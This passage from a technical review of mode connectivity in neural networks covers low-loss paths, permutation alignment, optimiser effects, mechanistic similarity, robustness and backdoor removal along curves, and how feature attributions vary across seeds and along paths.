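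Training can keep changing the network's weights after it gets every training sum right, because a correct answer can still have nonzero loss. In one run with half of the 9,409 sums as training data, training accuracy reached 100% after about 1,000 epochs. The training loss then kept falling, with oscillations, from about 0.002 to 0.0002 as validation accuracy approached 99%. This suggests that a path of mostly low training loss connects a network that fits only the training sums to one that also answers new ones.

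Changing how the data were split could prevent this. Since x + y equals y + x, a random split puts the reversed versions of many validation sums in the training set. Tian and colleagues instead kept each sum and its reversal in the same set, without changing the network, the training settings or the proportion of training data. Validation accuracy stayed low in all ten runs, which used different seeds and splits.

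To see what had changed, they counted how many sums appeared in the training data in at least one order. The usual random split covers about 75% of them, and the symmetric split covers only 50%. When they made the symmetric split gradually more random, grokking returned as coverage rose from 65% to 68%. When they instead varied the size of a random training set, grokking appeared between 64% and 70% coverage. This close agreement is good evidence that the number of distinct sums matters more than the total number of examples.

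It is weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title that misalignment causes grokking. Any network that fits the training set but fails on the validation set is, by definition, inside the training set's low-loss region and outside the validation set's. Saying that the regions are misaligned therefore partly restates what happened, and a lack of information in the training data explains the effect of the symmetric split just as well.

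Tian and colleagues also can't measure the overlap directly, because computing volumes in such a large space is infeasible. Instead, they trained networks with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay and counted the outcomes. With more data, fewer combinations ended in memorisation and more led to generalisation without delay, which fits their account. In a second test, they tried to lower training loss while raising validation loss. This became harder with more data, but training accuracy also fell close to zero on the largest dataset, and they concede that the networks may simply have become harder to train.

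### One reordering for several networks

Low-loss regions can have complicated shapes even when they are connected, and some of that complexity may come from the arbitrary order of the units. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* shows that, for the networks without nonlinear activations that it covers, this order accounts for all the disconnected pieces. If the layers have at least two units, reordering the units can always bring two zero-loss settings of the weights onto the same piece, though the path between them may be curved.

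*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) tested whether one permutation works for more than one pair of ordinary networks. A permutation that aligned two trained networks also greatly lowered the error barriers between matching checkpoints from earlier in their training. The same permutation worked for other networks in the same linearly connected region, and for versions of the two networks made by repeatedly removing small weights. A permutation computed from the starting weights did not lower the barriers after training. The correspondence between units therefore seems to hold throughout training, although the methods can find it only once the networks have learned something.

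In the strong version of the conjecture, each network has one order of its neurons that suits all the others. The paper tests this with three networks. The researchers aligned two of them with the third, then measured the barrier between those two, which they had not aligned directly with each other. The alignment lowered the barrier, and did so more in wider networks. The result is encouraging but limited, and width itself may explain some of the trend, since very wide networks can be merged without any reordering.

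The paper argues that if the strong version held, the loss landscape would be convex once the order of the units was accounted for. This doesn't follow from the definition, because the loss could be low along the straight lines between every two of three networks but high inside the triangle those lines form.

### Networks trained with different optimisers

The optimiser can also determine which part of a low-loss region training reaches. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, with the newer Muon. Both apply weight decay of strength λ. Earlier work showed that if AdamW converges, every weight ends up between −1/λ and 1/λ. Muon instead keeps each weight matrix's largest singular value, the most the matrix can stretch an input, at or below 1/λ.

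For instance, a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are all 1/λ meets AdamW's limit, but its largest singular value is 2/λ, twice what Muon allows. With equal λ, every solution allowed by Muon's limit is also allowed by AdamW's, because no entry of a matrix is larger than its largest singular value. The two sets of solutions can therefore be disjoint only if the optimisers use different weight decay.

Zhang and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the zero-loss solutions within either optimiser's limit form a connected set if the layer is wide enough. For Muon, the required width is 4P, where P is the number of ways a single unit can divide the training inputs into those that activate it and those that don't. The proof merges units that respond to the same inputs and have output weights of the same sign. This leaves at most 2P units in use, so at least half the layer is spare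 and the path can proceed much as it does for dropout-stable networks.

P can grow as fast as N^r, where r is the number of independent directions in the data, so this width is far beyond that of practical networks. The theorem also guarantees only that the path stays within the optimiser's limit. The optimiser might never reach the networks along that path.

In narrow networks, whether two solutions are connected can depend on the optimiser. Zhang and colleagues construct a small example in which AdamW and Muon converge to different zero-loss regions, and they prove that every path between these regions crosses a loss barrier. Two solutions from the same optimiser can be joined by a path of zero loss.

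GPT-2 models showed no such separation. Straight lines between the models had substantial loss barriers, but low-loss paths connected pairs trained with the same optimiser and pairs trained with different ones. AdamW's weight matrices had a few unusually large singular values, while Muon's singular values were more tightly concentrated. Low-loss paths between models trained with the same optimiser preserved their optimiser's pattern, and those from an AdamW model to a Muon model gradually changed from one pattern to the other.

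## Whether connected networks compute their answers in the same way

Every network on a low-loss path gives mostly right answers, but they may compute those answers in different ways. If the cows in a photo collection usually stand on grass, one classifier may recognise a cow by its shape and another by the grass. Comparing their losses on that collection would not reveal this difference.

### Mechanisms defined by what a network ignores

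Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, compare networks by the changes to the input that leave their performance intact. They assume that independent hidden variables z1 to zm generate each example, with one variable for shape, say, and another for background. An intervention sets one variable zi to a new value α and leaves the others alone. A network f is invariant to changes in zi if they don't alter its average loss on the dataset D:

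L(f, D) = average over α of L(f, D with zi set to α)

Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same interventions. A network that recognises cows by their shape is invariant to changes in the background, but one that relies on the grass around them is not, so the two are mechanistically dissimilar.

The definition depends on which interventions the researcher tries. It also ignores degree, so a network that relies heavily on background counts as similar to one that relies on it slightly. Finally, it covers only behaviour. Two networks with the same invariances may still use different algorithms, and detecting this requires examining their weights or activations.

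### Curved paths between different mechanisms

Lubana and colleagues planted misleading cues in standard image datasets to obtain networks with known mechanisms. In their version of CIFAR-10, a 3 × 3 pixel box appears at a position that depends on the image's class. In their CIFAR-100 version, the box's colour gives the first digit of the class number and its position gives the second. A third dataset, Dominoes, joins each CIFAR-10 photograph to a picture of clothing that indicates the photograph's class.

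Networks tend to learn the easiest cue available, so those trained with these cues came to rely on them. The group tested each network on images with the correct cue, no cue or a random cue, and on images that kept the cue but had a random photograph in place of the original. Randomizing the cue did not affect the accuracy of networks trained without cues, but it sharply reduced the accuracy of those trained with them.

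Both kinds of network do well on images with correct cues, so both are modes for that dataset. Quadratic Bézier curves connected them at low loss for both VGG-13 and ResNet-18. This agrees with the theorems on spare units, which concern only the loss and apply regardless of which features the networks use. The straight lines between the networks had loss barriers, even after the researchers reordered the units to match. Networks at different points along the curves reacted differently to altered images, which was inevitable because the two endpoints did.

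Networks along a curve can also differ in their resistance to attack while performing equally well on ordinary images. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Zhao, Chen and colleagues used ordinary CIFAR-10 images to train Bézier curves between VGG networks. Some of these networks had ordinary training, and others had adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes. At nine points on each curve, they generated new attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range.

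Ordinary loss had no barrier along the curve for any combination of networks, but loss on the attacked images rose between the two ends in every case. The rise was clearer when at least one of the two networks was adversarially trained. When both were, the curve passed through networks less robust than either.

The loss on attacked images closely followed how sharply the ordinary loss curves as the image changes. For a small change δ to an image x, the loss is approximately

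L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½·δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient with respect to the image and H is the matrix of second derivatives. If L(x) is constant along the path, any difference in robustness must come from the other two terms. Zhao and colleagues found a high correlation between the loss under attack and the largest eigenvalue of H.

This loss of robustness can be avoided. Zhao and colleagues found robust paths between the networks by training the curve on attacked images. Tatro and colleagues found that aligning the networks first also helps.

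Two networks can share a mechanism that is absent from networks on the path between them. Zhao and colleagues planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger appears. They added a small pattern to 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed those images' labels to a single class. Two VGG networks trained on this data classified 85% and 87% of clean images correctly, and the attack worked on at least 98% of images with the pattern. The group then trained a curve between the two networks on 2,500 clean images. The network a tenth of the way along the curve classified 88% of clean images correctly, and the attack worked only 1.1% of the time.

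Fine-tuning one network on the same 2,500 images gave 84% accuracy and an attack success rate of 1.5%, so much of the protection against the attack probably came from the clean data. The curve had a clearer advantage for a ResNet trained on photographs of house numbers. With 250 clean images, the attack still worked 63% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 4.3% on the curve.

The networks along a trained curve depend on the data used to train the curve, so the curve's existence is weak evidence about whether the two networks it connects compute their answers in the same way.

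### What a barrier on the straight line implies

A straight line has no trainable points, so the networks along it depend only on the two endpoints and any alignment applied to them. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss line joins two networks, even after they are aligned to account for the architecture's symmetries, the networks must be mechanistically dissimilar. Equivalently, they conjecture that a straight low-loss line can always join networks with the same invariances after suitable alignment. They do not conjecture the converse, that a straight low-loss line implies similar mechanisms.

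The main evidence comes from fine-tuning. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on images that contained a cue to their class, then fine-tuned them for 100 epochs on images without the cue. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the cue. A barrier appeared between the two networks when the learning rate was large, or when the cue had matched the class in every original training image. In those cases, the fine-tuned network also responded differently to altered images than the original did. With a perfect cue, the original network had learned to ignore the photographs themselves, so it had to learn a new mechanism during fine-tuning.

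These results fit the conjecture, but a large learning rate also moves the weights further, which could cause both the barrier and the new behaviour. The barriers between networks trained separately with and without cues are weaker evidence, because reordering neurons often leaves a barrier between independently trained ResNets of ordinary width even when both learned from the same data.

The paper's proof concerns the opposite direction. It covers networks with one hidden layer whose output is the average of N relu units:

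f(x) = (1/N)·Σ relu(wi·x)

The theorem applies to two zero-loss networks that rely on features of different complexity, which roughly means that their decision boundaries need different numbers of straight pieces. No reordering of units gives a straight zero-loss path between such networks, so some dissimilar networks are not linearly connected. The conjecture is that all unconnected networks are dissimilar. The theorem supports the converse, that dissimilar networks are unconnected, and doesn't imply the conjecture, though Lubana and colleagues present it as confirming the conjecture in a simple setting.

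The proof uses the fact that, for a given example, wi·x changes at a constant rate along the line. Each unit's output is therefore either linear or has one upward bend, where the unit switches on or off. If the loss stays at zero, the average of these outputs must stay constant. Upward bends can't cancel one another, so no unit can switch on or off partway. Corresponding units must then be active on the same examples in both networks.

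Lubana and colleagues argue that networks using features of different complexity can't satisfy this condition. Their argument relies on a unit being active with probability 1/(2K), where K is the complexity, but this is undefined for the simplest features, which have K = 0. The first part of the proof also requires all output weights to be positive, but ordinary networks have output weights of both signs, so bends in different units can cancel.

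The results of an experiment with 512 hidden units were consistent with the theorem. The group trained some networks on a simple feature and others on a complex one. After their hidden units were reordered, a low-loss line connected two networks that used the complex feature, even though they came from different seeds. A network that used the simple feature could not be joined in this way to one that used the complex feature.

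### Counterexamples in both directions

Two networks joined by a straight low-loss line can still have different mechanisms. In the earlier example, a·x1 + b·x2, the loss is zero all along the line between the weights (a, b) = (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the first network is invariant to x2 and the second to x1, so they are mechanistically dissimilar.

Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this exception for linear models but consider it unimportant in practice, because they expect training to find all predictive features of equal complexity. Training does so in the example if it starts from a = b = 0, since it then ends at a = b = 1/2. But if the starting weights are random, the initial difference between a and b persists.

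Whether the conjecture fails depends on which symmetries it allows for. The main text includes architectural symmetries in general, while the appendix mentions only reordering. Suppose a network has one hidden unit, f(x) = v·relu(w·x). The weights (w, v) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input, so the two networks share every invariance. At the midpoint, the weights are (5.5, 0.55), and the output for x = 1 is 3.025 instead of 1. With a target of 1 and squared error as the loss, the barrier is about 4.1. If 10 and 0.1 are replaced with k and 1/k, the barrier grows without limit as k increases. Reordering can't remove the barrier, because there is only one hidden unit.

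*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* proves that barriers can be arbitrarily large in multi-layer networks with an activation such as leaky ReLU between the last two layers. Under further assumptions, this is true even with the neurons reordered. The appendix's version of the conjecture is therefore false if it covers every mode with zero loss. These examples don't refute the main version, because rescaling is also a symmetry of the architecture. Lubana and colleagues also restrict their claim to networks that SGD finds, and argue that SGD is very unlikely to reach weights scaled so unevenly.

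### Fine-tuning towards a barrier

If a barrier does imply different mechanisms, creating one should change how a network works. Lubana and colleagues built a method on this idea, connectivity-based fine-tuning. It starts from a network θC that relies on a cue and minimises

L(θ) = Lclean(θ) + average over t of |1 − Lcue((1 − t)θ + tθC)| + (1/K)·Σk ‖hk,clean − hk,cue‖²

The first term is the loss on a small set of images without cues. The second pushes the loss on images with cues towards 1 at random points on the line to θC, which creates a barrier. The third makes hk, the average activation of the last hidden layer for class k (one of K classes), similar with and without cues, so that the network learns to ignore the cue.

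The table gives test accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 networks fine-tuned on 2,500 images without cues. In the original training data, 70% of the images had a cue. A network that ignores the cue should do about equally well in the first three columns and no better than chance (10% for CIFAR-10 and 1% for CIFAR-100) in the last.

| Dataset and fine-tuning | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Random photograph |
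|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 75.8 | 98.6 | 27.7 | 78.6 |
| CIFAR-10, without the barrier term | 75.9 | 90 | 72.1 | 18.6 |
| CIFAR-10, full method | 73.2 | 69.2 | 72.3 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 40.3 | 99.6 | 12.3 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100, without the barrier term | 40.2 | 99.9 | 13.7 | 88.9 |
| CIFAR-100, full method | 38.5 | 66.7 | 34.7 | 21.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the third term alone removed most of the harm from a random cue, and the barrier term removed most of the remaining reliance on the cue. On CIFAR-100, the method changed almost nothing without the barrier term. Even with the full method, accuracy was still 28 points higher with a correct cue than with none, so the claim that it makes networks "completely invariant" to cues is too strong.

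A barrier alone doesn't determine which new mechanism a network learns. On Dominoes, fine-tuning without the third term gave 74.6% accuracy without a cue but only 28.2% with a correct cue. Lubana and colleagues explain that a network trained this way can create the barrier by learning to avoid the answer the cue suggests.

### Text classifiers that share a pretrained model

Language tasks provide evidence without planted cues. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied 100 BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 started from the same pretrained weights, and only the data order and the starting weights of the final layer differed, so these are branched networks.

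A model can often succeed on MNLI by checking whether the two sentences contain the same words. This shortcut fails on "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat", which share their main words but describe different events. HANS, a separate test set, contains many such pairs.

To compare the models, the group used the convexity gap, the largest barrier between any two points on the line joining two models. This measure can detect a hump inside a dip in the loss, which the ordinary barrier may miss. The group computed these gaps from the loss on ordinary MNLI examples and used them to sort the models into two clusters.

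The clusters had similar accuracy on MNLI, at 84.4% and 83.9%. On the HANS examples designed to make the word-overlap shortcut fail, the larger cluster averaged 30.1% and the smaller one, with 12 models, averaged 9.6%. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models in the smaller cluster treat sentences as unordered collections of words, while those in the larger one use syntax. Models in the larger cluster still got most of these examples wrong, and they tended to use a different shortcut, based on phrases that the two sentences share.

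Two other tasks gave weaker evidence. Among 100 models trained to recognise duplicate questions, the two clusters had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.436 and 0.424 on a test with rearranged words. Relative to the spread within the larger cluster, they differed more clearly on ordinary examples, so the clusters may reflect general quality more than a particular shortcut. In a grammar task, one of the 48 models accounted for all the substantial gaps. It did better than the others on sentences from new sources, but one model is not enough to establish a pattern.

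Clusters may also depend on the pretrained model. Models fine-tuned from RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, had gaps of similar size without clear clusters, so barriers don't always sort models by strategy. Training BERT's final layer alone before fine-tuning the rest greatly reduced the gaps and the clustering. The distance between models' weights also predicted HANS performance well, so barriers may add little information beyond that distance.

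The order of the units probably doesn't explain the barriers. When Juneja and colleagues applied the matching methods of *Git Re-Basin* to the units within each attention head, the best match they found left the units where they were, though a better reordering might still exist.

Behaviour also changed along lines without a barrier. Between two models that relied on word overlap, loss on HANS fell towards the middle, although accuracy didn't always improve. The group also trained curves between models from different clusters. Loss on MNLI stayed nearly constant along these curves, but loss on HANS peaked between the ends.

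The clusters provide little evidence about independently trained networks. Without alignment, almost all pairs of independently trained networks of ordinary width have high barriers between them, so barrier height can't distinguish networks that use a shortcut from those that don't.

### Activations along a straight line

*Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* examines the activations inside interpolated networks. Let f⁽ℓ⁾(θ) be the list of activations in layer ℓ for a given input. Networks A and B have layerwise linear feature connectivity if, for every layer and every α between 0 and 1, there is a positive number c such that

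c·f⁽ℓ⁾(αθA + (1 − α)θB) = α·f⁽ℓ⁾(θA) + (1 − α)·f⁽ℓ⁾(θB)

Averaging the weights then has the same effect as averaging the activations, apart from their overall size. For example, if two units have activations (2, 0) in A and (0, 2) in B, their activations at the midpoint are equal.

Tests of this covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, using branched networks and independent networks with reordered units. In nearly all layers, the cosine similarity between the two sides was close to 1 at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way along the line. This match was not trivial, because the activations of A and B clearly differed. Independent networks without reordered units did not show it.

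The property implies low error along the line between A and B. If A and B each misclassify at most a fraction ε of the examples, every network between them misclassifies at most 2ε. When both classify an example correctly, the correct class has the highest score in both, and therefore in their weighted average.

Two conditions together are enough to produce the property in relu networks. First, a unit's inputs a in network A and b in network B must satisfy

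relu(αa + (1 − α)b) = α·relu(a) + (1 − α)·relu(b)

which holds when a and b have the same sign. The proof of Lubana and colleagues uses essentially the same condition, that corresponding units are active on the same examples. The second condition concerns the mixing of weights and signals. If WA and WB are a layer's weights and HA and HB its inputs, multiplying the averaged weights by the averaged inputs produces the cross terms WA·HB and WB·HA. The products combine correctly if

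WA·HB + WB·HA = WA·HA + WB·HB

Aligning the units helps satisfy this second condition. In 2026, Bürgin and colleagues also treated nearly linear change in the hidden activations as sufficient for a low barrier between networks with built-in fixed weights.

None of this requires A and B to use the same mechanism. For example, the network a·x1 + b·x2 satisfies the formula exactly, with c = 1, but it shifts from depending on x1 to depending on x2 along the line. The formula describes how an interpolated network blends the activations of A and B, and those activations may represent different things.

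Very wide networks blend in another way. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that the second condition fails for independent wide networks without alignment, even though the line between them has nearly constant accuracy. The paper proposes a different formula:

f⁽ℓ⁾(λθA + (1 − λ)θB) = λ^ℓ·f⁽ℓ⁾(θA) + (1 − λ)^ℓ·f⁽ℓ⁾(θB)

The exponents arise when the cross terms vanish, so that A's weights barely respond to B's signals and vice versa. The merged network then acts like an ensemble, summing the two networks' outputs. In a ten-layer network three quarters of the way from B to A, A's output would have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times the weight of B's, so most of the change from B's answers to A's would happen near the midpoint.

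In tests at the midpoint, the last layer's output in wide networks pointed in almost the same direction as the average of the two original networks' outputs. This supports the ensemble account but can't distinguish the two formulas, because both give A and B equal weight there. The effect disappeared when weight decay was weak, so it also depends on how the networks were trained. Each pair of networks learned the same task from the same data, and the experiments did not test whether the two relied on different features. But if the cross terms vanish, a straight low-loss line can exist even when the two networks have no mechanism in common.

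## How feature attributions differ between seeds and along a path

Two equally accurate networks trained from different seeds may approve the same loan based on different features, one mainly on the applicant's income and the other on a long credit history. Comparing the networks shows how much their explanations differ, and a low-loss path between them lets researchers track how the explanation changes from one network to the other.

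### Following a score along a path

The procedure works for any explanation that can be turned into a number. It computes a score s(θ), such as the attribution to income averaged over a fixed set of applicants, at sampled points along the path. It also measures the loss on training data and on new data at those points, since a drop in performance could itself change the score.

The variation in a feature's score along paths can be compared with its variation between seeds. D is the average difference in score between two networks trained from different seeds, estimated from many seeds. R is the highest score along a path minus the lowest. R is never smaller than the difference between the path's two ends, so its average over many paths between randomly chosen networks should be at least D. If that average is close to D, scores mostly stay between their end values, but if it is much larger,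 the paths pass through networks whose explanations resemble neither end. For example, if income scores 0.5 and 0.6 at the ends but 0.1 in the middle, the path contains a good network of a kind that ordinary training may rarely produce.

Attributions to the input are easy to compare, because every network receives the same inputs. To compare attributions to hidden units between seeds, researchers have to align the units first, because "unit 1" in one network doesn't correspond to "unit 1" in the other. Along a path, each unit keeps its place in the list of weights, so "unit 1" refers to the same unit throughout.

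### The values in between

If the score is a continuous function of the weights, it changes continuously along a path, so by the intermediate value theorem it takes every value between s(θA) and s(θB). For example, if the attribution to income is 0.7 in network A and 0.1 in network B, some network on the path has an attribution of 0.4. If the attribution is positive in A and negative in B, it is zero somewhere on the path. All these networks have a loss below the path's threshold, so low loss can't be a reason to prefer any one value in the range.

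The argument applies to only one attribution score at a time. If income's score falls from 0.7 to 0.1 along the path while debt's rises from 0.1 to 0.7, each score equals 0.4 at some network on the path, but these may be different networks. The argument also doesn't imply that training would ever reach the networks between the endpoints.

Thresholded outputs, by contrast, can jump even when the network has hardly changed. One example is a top-k list, which names the k features with the largest attributions. Suppose three features have attributions of 0.5, 0.31 and 0.29, so the top-2 list contains the first and second. If the last two values gradually trade places, the third feature replaces the second as soon as they cross, and the list's overlap with the original drops from 1 to 0.5. The sign of an attribution can also flip suddenly as the attribution passes through zero.

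Gradients of ReLU networks can jump as well. For example, as b falls from 0 to −2, the output of f(x) = relu(x + b) at x = 1 falls continuously from 1 to 0 and then stays there, but the gradient jumps from 1 to 0 when b reaches −1. The continuity argument therefore fails for the gradient at a single input, though it holds for scores based on differences in output, such as the effect of blanking out a feature. SmoothGrad softens the jumps by averaging the gradients at many noisy copies of the input. With 50 copies, the jump of 1 in this example becomes a series of smaller steps, typically of 1/50.

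### Explaining the function and explaining its parts

Along a path between networks, one explanation can change while another stays the same. This happens on the path that swaps two units using a spare third unit, where the network computes f(x) = x at every point. The table gives the input gradient, the contribution of unit 1 to the output, and the loss after deleting unit 1, averaged over the examples x = 1 and x = −1.

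| Point on the path | Input gradient | Unit 1 at x = 1 | Unit 1 at x = −1 | Loss without unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Halfway through move 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| After move 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway through move 4 | 1 | 0 | −1/2 | 1/8 |
| End | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |

The input gradient, like any attribution method that uses only a network's inputs and outputs, can't change while the function stays the same. Deleting a unit tests how the network divides the work among its parts, and this division changes a great deal. Unit 1 starts out handling positive inputs, becomes useless, and ends up handling negative ones.

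The choice of summary also matters. The loss after deleting unit 1 is the same at both ends of the path, and only the results for individual examples show that its role has changed. Halfway through move 2, units 1 and 3 share the positive inputs equally, so no one-to-one matching of units recovers the original roles.

From one trained network to another, both the function and the way its computation is divided among units usually change. One should therefore check whether the network's outputs have changed at the same points before interpreting a change in a unit's importance as a change in what the network does.

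### Ensembles sampled from connecting curves

Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) studied mode connectivity and feature attributions together in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*. They used five financial datasets, including ones on home equity loans (HELOC), German credit records and loan defaults (Give Me Some Credit, or GMSC). For each dataset, they trained 1,000 small networks with three hidden layers, changing only the starting weights.

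The comparison used three measures of agreement between networks. Suppose network A's top three features for an applicant are income (positive), debt (negative) and age (positive), and network B's are income (positive), debt (negative) and savings (positive).

- Sign agreement is the share of top features that appear in both lists with the same sign, here 2/3.
- Signed-set agreement is 1 if the two lists contain the same features with the same signs, and 0 otherwise. Here it is 0.
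- Consistent direction of contribution is 1 if every feature that appears in both lists has the same sign in each. Here it is 1, because income is positive in both lists and debt is negative in both.

Single networks often disagreed in their feature attributions. With SmoothGrad on HELOC, pairs of networks had an average sign agreement of 0.65 for the top five features, but their signed lists matched completely only 6% of the time. The scores are hard to compare across datasets because the number of features varies. Adult Income has only six, so any two top-five lists share at least four features, whereas Default Credit has 90.

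To reduce the disagreement, Ley and colleagues averaged the outputs of several networks and explained the average. The first method, an ordinary ensemble, uses the trained networks as they are. The second, weight perturbation, makes 50 or 100 copies of each network, adds random noise to the first layer of each copy, and averages the copies' outputs. The third joins pairs of networks with quadratic Bézier curves, samples networks uniformly along the curves, and averages their outputs. A fourth combines the previous two by adding noise to the sampled networks.

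The table gives the average signed-set agreement for the top five SmoothGrad features, with four trained networks per ensemble. Each method has 50 ensembles built from separate sets of networks, and the average covers all 1,225 pairs of ensembles.

| Dataset | Single network | Ordinary ensemble | Weight perturbation | Curves | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
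| German Credit | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Adult Income | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Default Credit | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| GMSC | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Curves beat ordinary ensembles on every dataset here. With DeepSHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the features by comparing the input with background examples, curves did worse than ordinary ensembles on German Credit (0.22 against 0.27) and slightly worse on GMSC (0.58 against 0.60). The paper mentions only the German Credit exception.

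The combined method saved the most training. With plain input gradients on HELOC, it needed only two trained networks to raise signed-set agreement to about 40%, while ordinary ensembles needed 12. But the methods that save training put many more networks into each ensemble, so every prediction takes more computation.

The extra agreement from the curves is also indirect evidence that attributions don't change steadily from one network to the other. The gradient of an averaged output is the average of the gradients, so if an attribution moved steadily from a at one end of the curve to b at the other, averaging over the curve would give (a + b)/2, the same as averaging the two ends.

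This evidence is weak because, in their main experiments, Ley and colleagues trained each curve and its two ends together from scratch instead of joining finished networks. Training them together could itself change the explanations. The researchers checked that the start of such a curve lands close to the network trained separately from the same seed, and they report similar gains when they kept the ends fixed. But they compared whole ensembles and did not follow an attribution from one end of a curve to the other.

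The gain may not require distant networks. Weight perturbation, which stays close to each trained network, did about as well as curves on three of the five datasets and slightly better on HELOC. But it had an advantage because the group chose the amount of noise that maximised agreement while limiting the loss of test accuracy to one percentage point. They also found that agreement could keep rising with more noise even as accuracy fell. Agreement alone is therefore a poor goal, because noise can make explanations agree by obscuring both the networks' differences and some of what they learned.

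### Which source of randomness matters

Ley and colleagues varied only the starting weights, but training usually involves other random choices. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separately varied three of them: the starting weights, the order of the data, and the units that dropout switches off at each step. They trained 100 networks for each of these and another 100 with all three varying, and repeated this for several batch sizes. They used three tabular datasets and two image datasets.

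The paper defines the Rashomon set as the networks whose test accuracy is within ε of the best network in the group, with ε between 0.001 and 0.03. It measures the number of networks in the set, the number of test examples on which at least two of them disagree, and how much the top features overlap between pairs of networks that predict the same class.

On the tabular data, changing the data order or dropout mostly gave larger Rashomon sets than changing the starting weights. But the models in the smaller sets produced by different starting weights generally disagreed more in their predictions and overlapped less in their attributions. Varying all three usually gave results similar to varying the starting weights alone. The pattern held across four attribution methods. It was much weaker on images, but those experiments also used a different architecture, so the type of data may not be the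 reason.

The size of the set is the number of the 100 networks whose accuracy comes close to the best one's. It shrinks whenever accuracy varies more between runs, so it is a poor measure of how many good solutions exist. On ISOLET, a dataset of spoken letters, the standard deviation of accuracy at the smallest batch size was 1.6 points with different starting weights, 1.2 with different data orders and 0.9 with different dropout.

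The overlap result is more relevant to mode connectivity. Networks that differ only in data order or dropout are branched. Independently trained networks tend to have higher loss barriers than branched ones and, on this evidence, less similar attributions. Apicella and colleagues did not measure barriers, so it is unknown whether pairs with higher barriers also have less similar attributions.

All the branched networks also started from the same seed, 0, so their results may not be typical. On Waveform, another of the tabular datasets, the branched networks' mean accuracy was between 83.2% and 83.9%, compared with 84.0% to 84.5% for networks with different starting weights. Seed 0 may have been a poor starting point for this task.

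### Opposite maps from different seeds

*The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, October 2026) reported a more extreme disagreement, in which two networks produce opposite explanations. The paper studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and keep a vector for each patch, plus an extra vector called the class token. The final layer, or head, normally computes the answer from the class token. Patch decoding instead applies the head to each patch vector and records the score for the correct class. Many researchers read the resulting map as showing where the network detects the object.

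The group calls a network aligned if the object's patches score higher on average than the background's in at least two thirds of images, and inverted if this happens in fewer than a third. Networks in between count as unexplainable. Of 25 public classifiers, 19 were aligned and four were inverted. An ordinary ViT-B/16 gave the object the higher score in 98.4% of images, while a version trained with sharpness-aware minimisation did so in only 6.4%, although both classified more than 91% of images correctly. All the models trained to match images with text were inverted.

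Those public models differ in much more than their seeds. To isolate the effect of the seed, Schaffer and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial images with an object hidden in random noise, using three seeds for each setting. In one setting, the three seeds produced one aligned, one inverted and one unexplainable network. The characteristics of the data made some outcomes more likely but didn't determine them. The paper illustrates the effect with eight selected settings, so it is unclear how often seeds disagree this strongly. Larger models might also behave differently.

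A small model shows how opposite maps can come from the same function. Let en be the evidence in patch n for some class, and v the total evidence over all patches. Attention adds αv to every token, where α is a number set by the weights, and the head divides by α to compensate. The class token contains αv and a patch token contains en + αv, so, up to a constant, their scores are

class token: log(αv/α) = log v

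patch n: log((en + αv)/α) = log(en/α + v)

Changing α changes the map but not the network's answer. Suppose the object patch has evidence 4 and two background patches have evidence 1 each, so v = 6. With α = 1, the object scores log 10 and the background patches score log 7, so the object stands out. With α = −1, the object scores log 2 and the background patches score log 5, so the background stands out. As α grows, all three scores approach log 6. Schaffer and colleagues prove that, on average over images, the map is aligned for every α > 0 and inverted for every α ≤ −1, as long as the object's values are distributed differently from the background's.

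Changing α alone doesn't give a path from one map to the other. At α = −1/2, the first patch would need the logarithm of −2, and at α = 0 the class token contains no evidence for the head to read. Spare capacity again makes a path possible. Each token gets an extra entry for the class, which starts at zero, and attention gradually writes v there as well. The head can then switch gradually from the original entry to the extra one while the class score stays at log v. Once the head no longer uses the original entry, α can pass from 1 through 0 to −1 without changing the class score, and the head can then switch back. Along this path, the map goes from aligned to flat to inverted, while the network gives the same answer for every image.

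The flat stage is unavoidable on any path where the difference between the object's score and the background's changes continuously, because that difference is positive at one end and negative at the other and so must pass through zero. In this example, patch decoding explains the network's parts, and the input gradient would be the same throughout. The group did not test whether low-loss paths also join the aligned and inverted networks in the seed experiments.

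### Averaging, reporting the spread and constraining training

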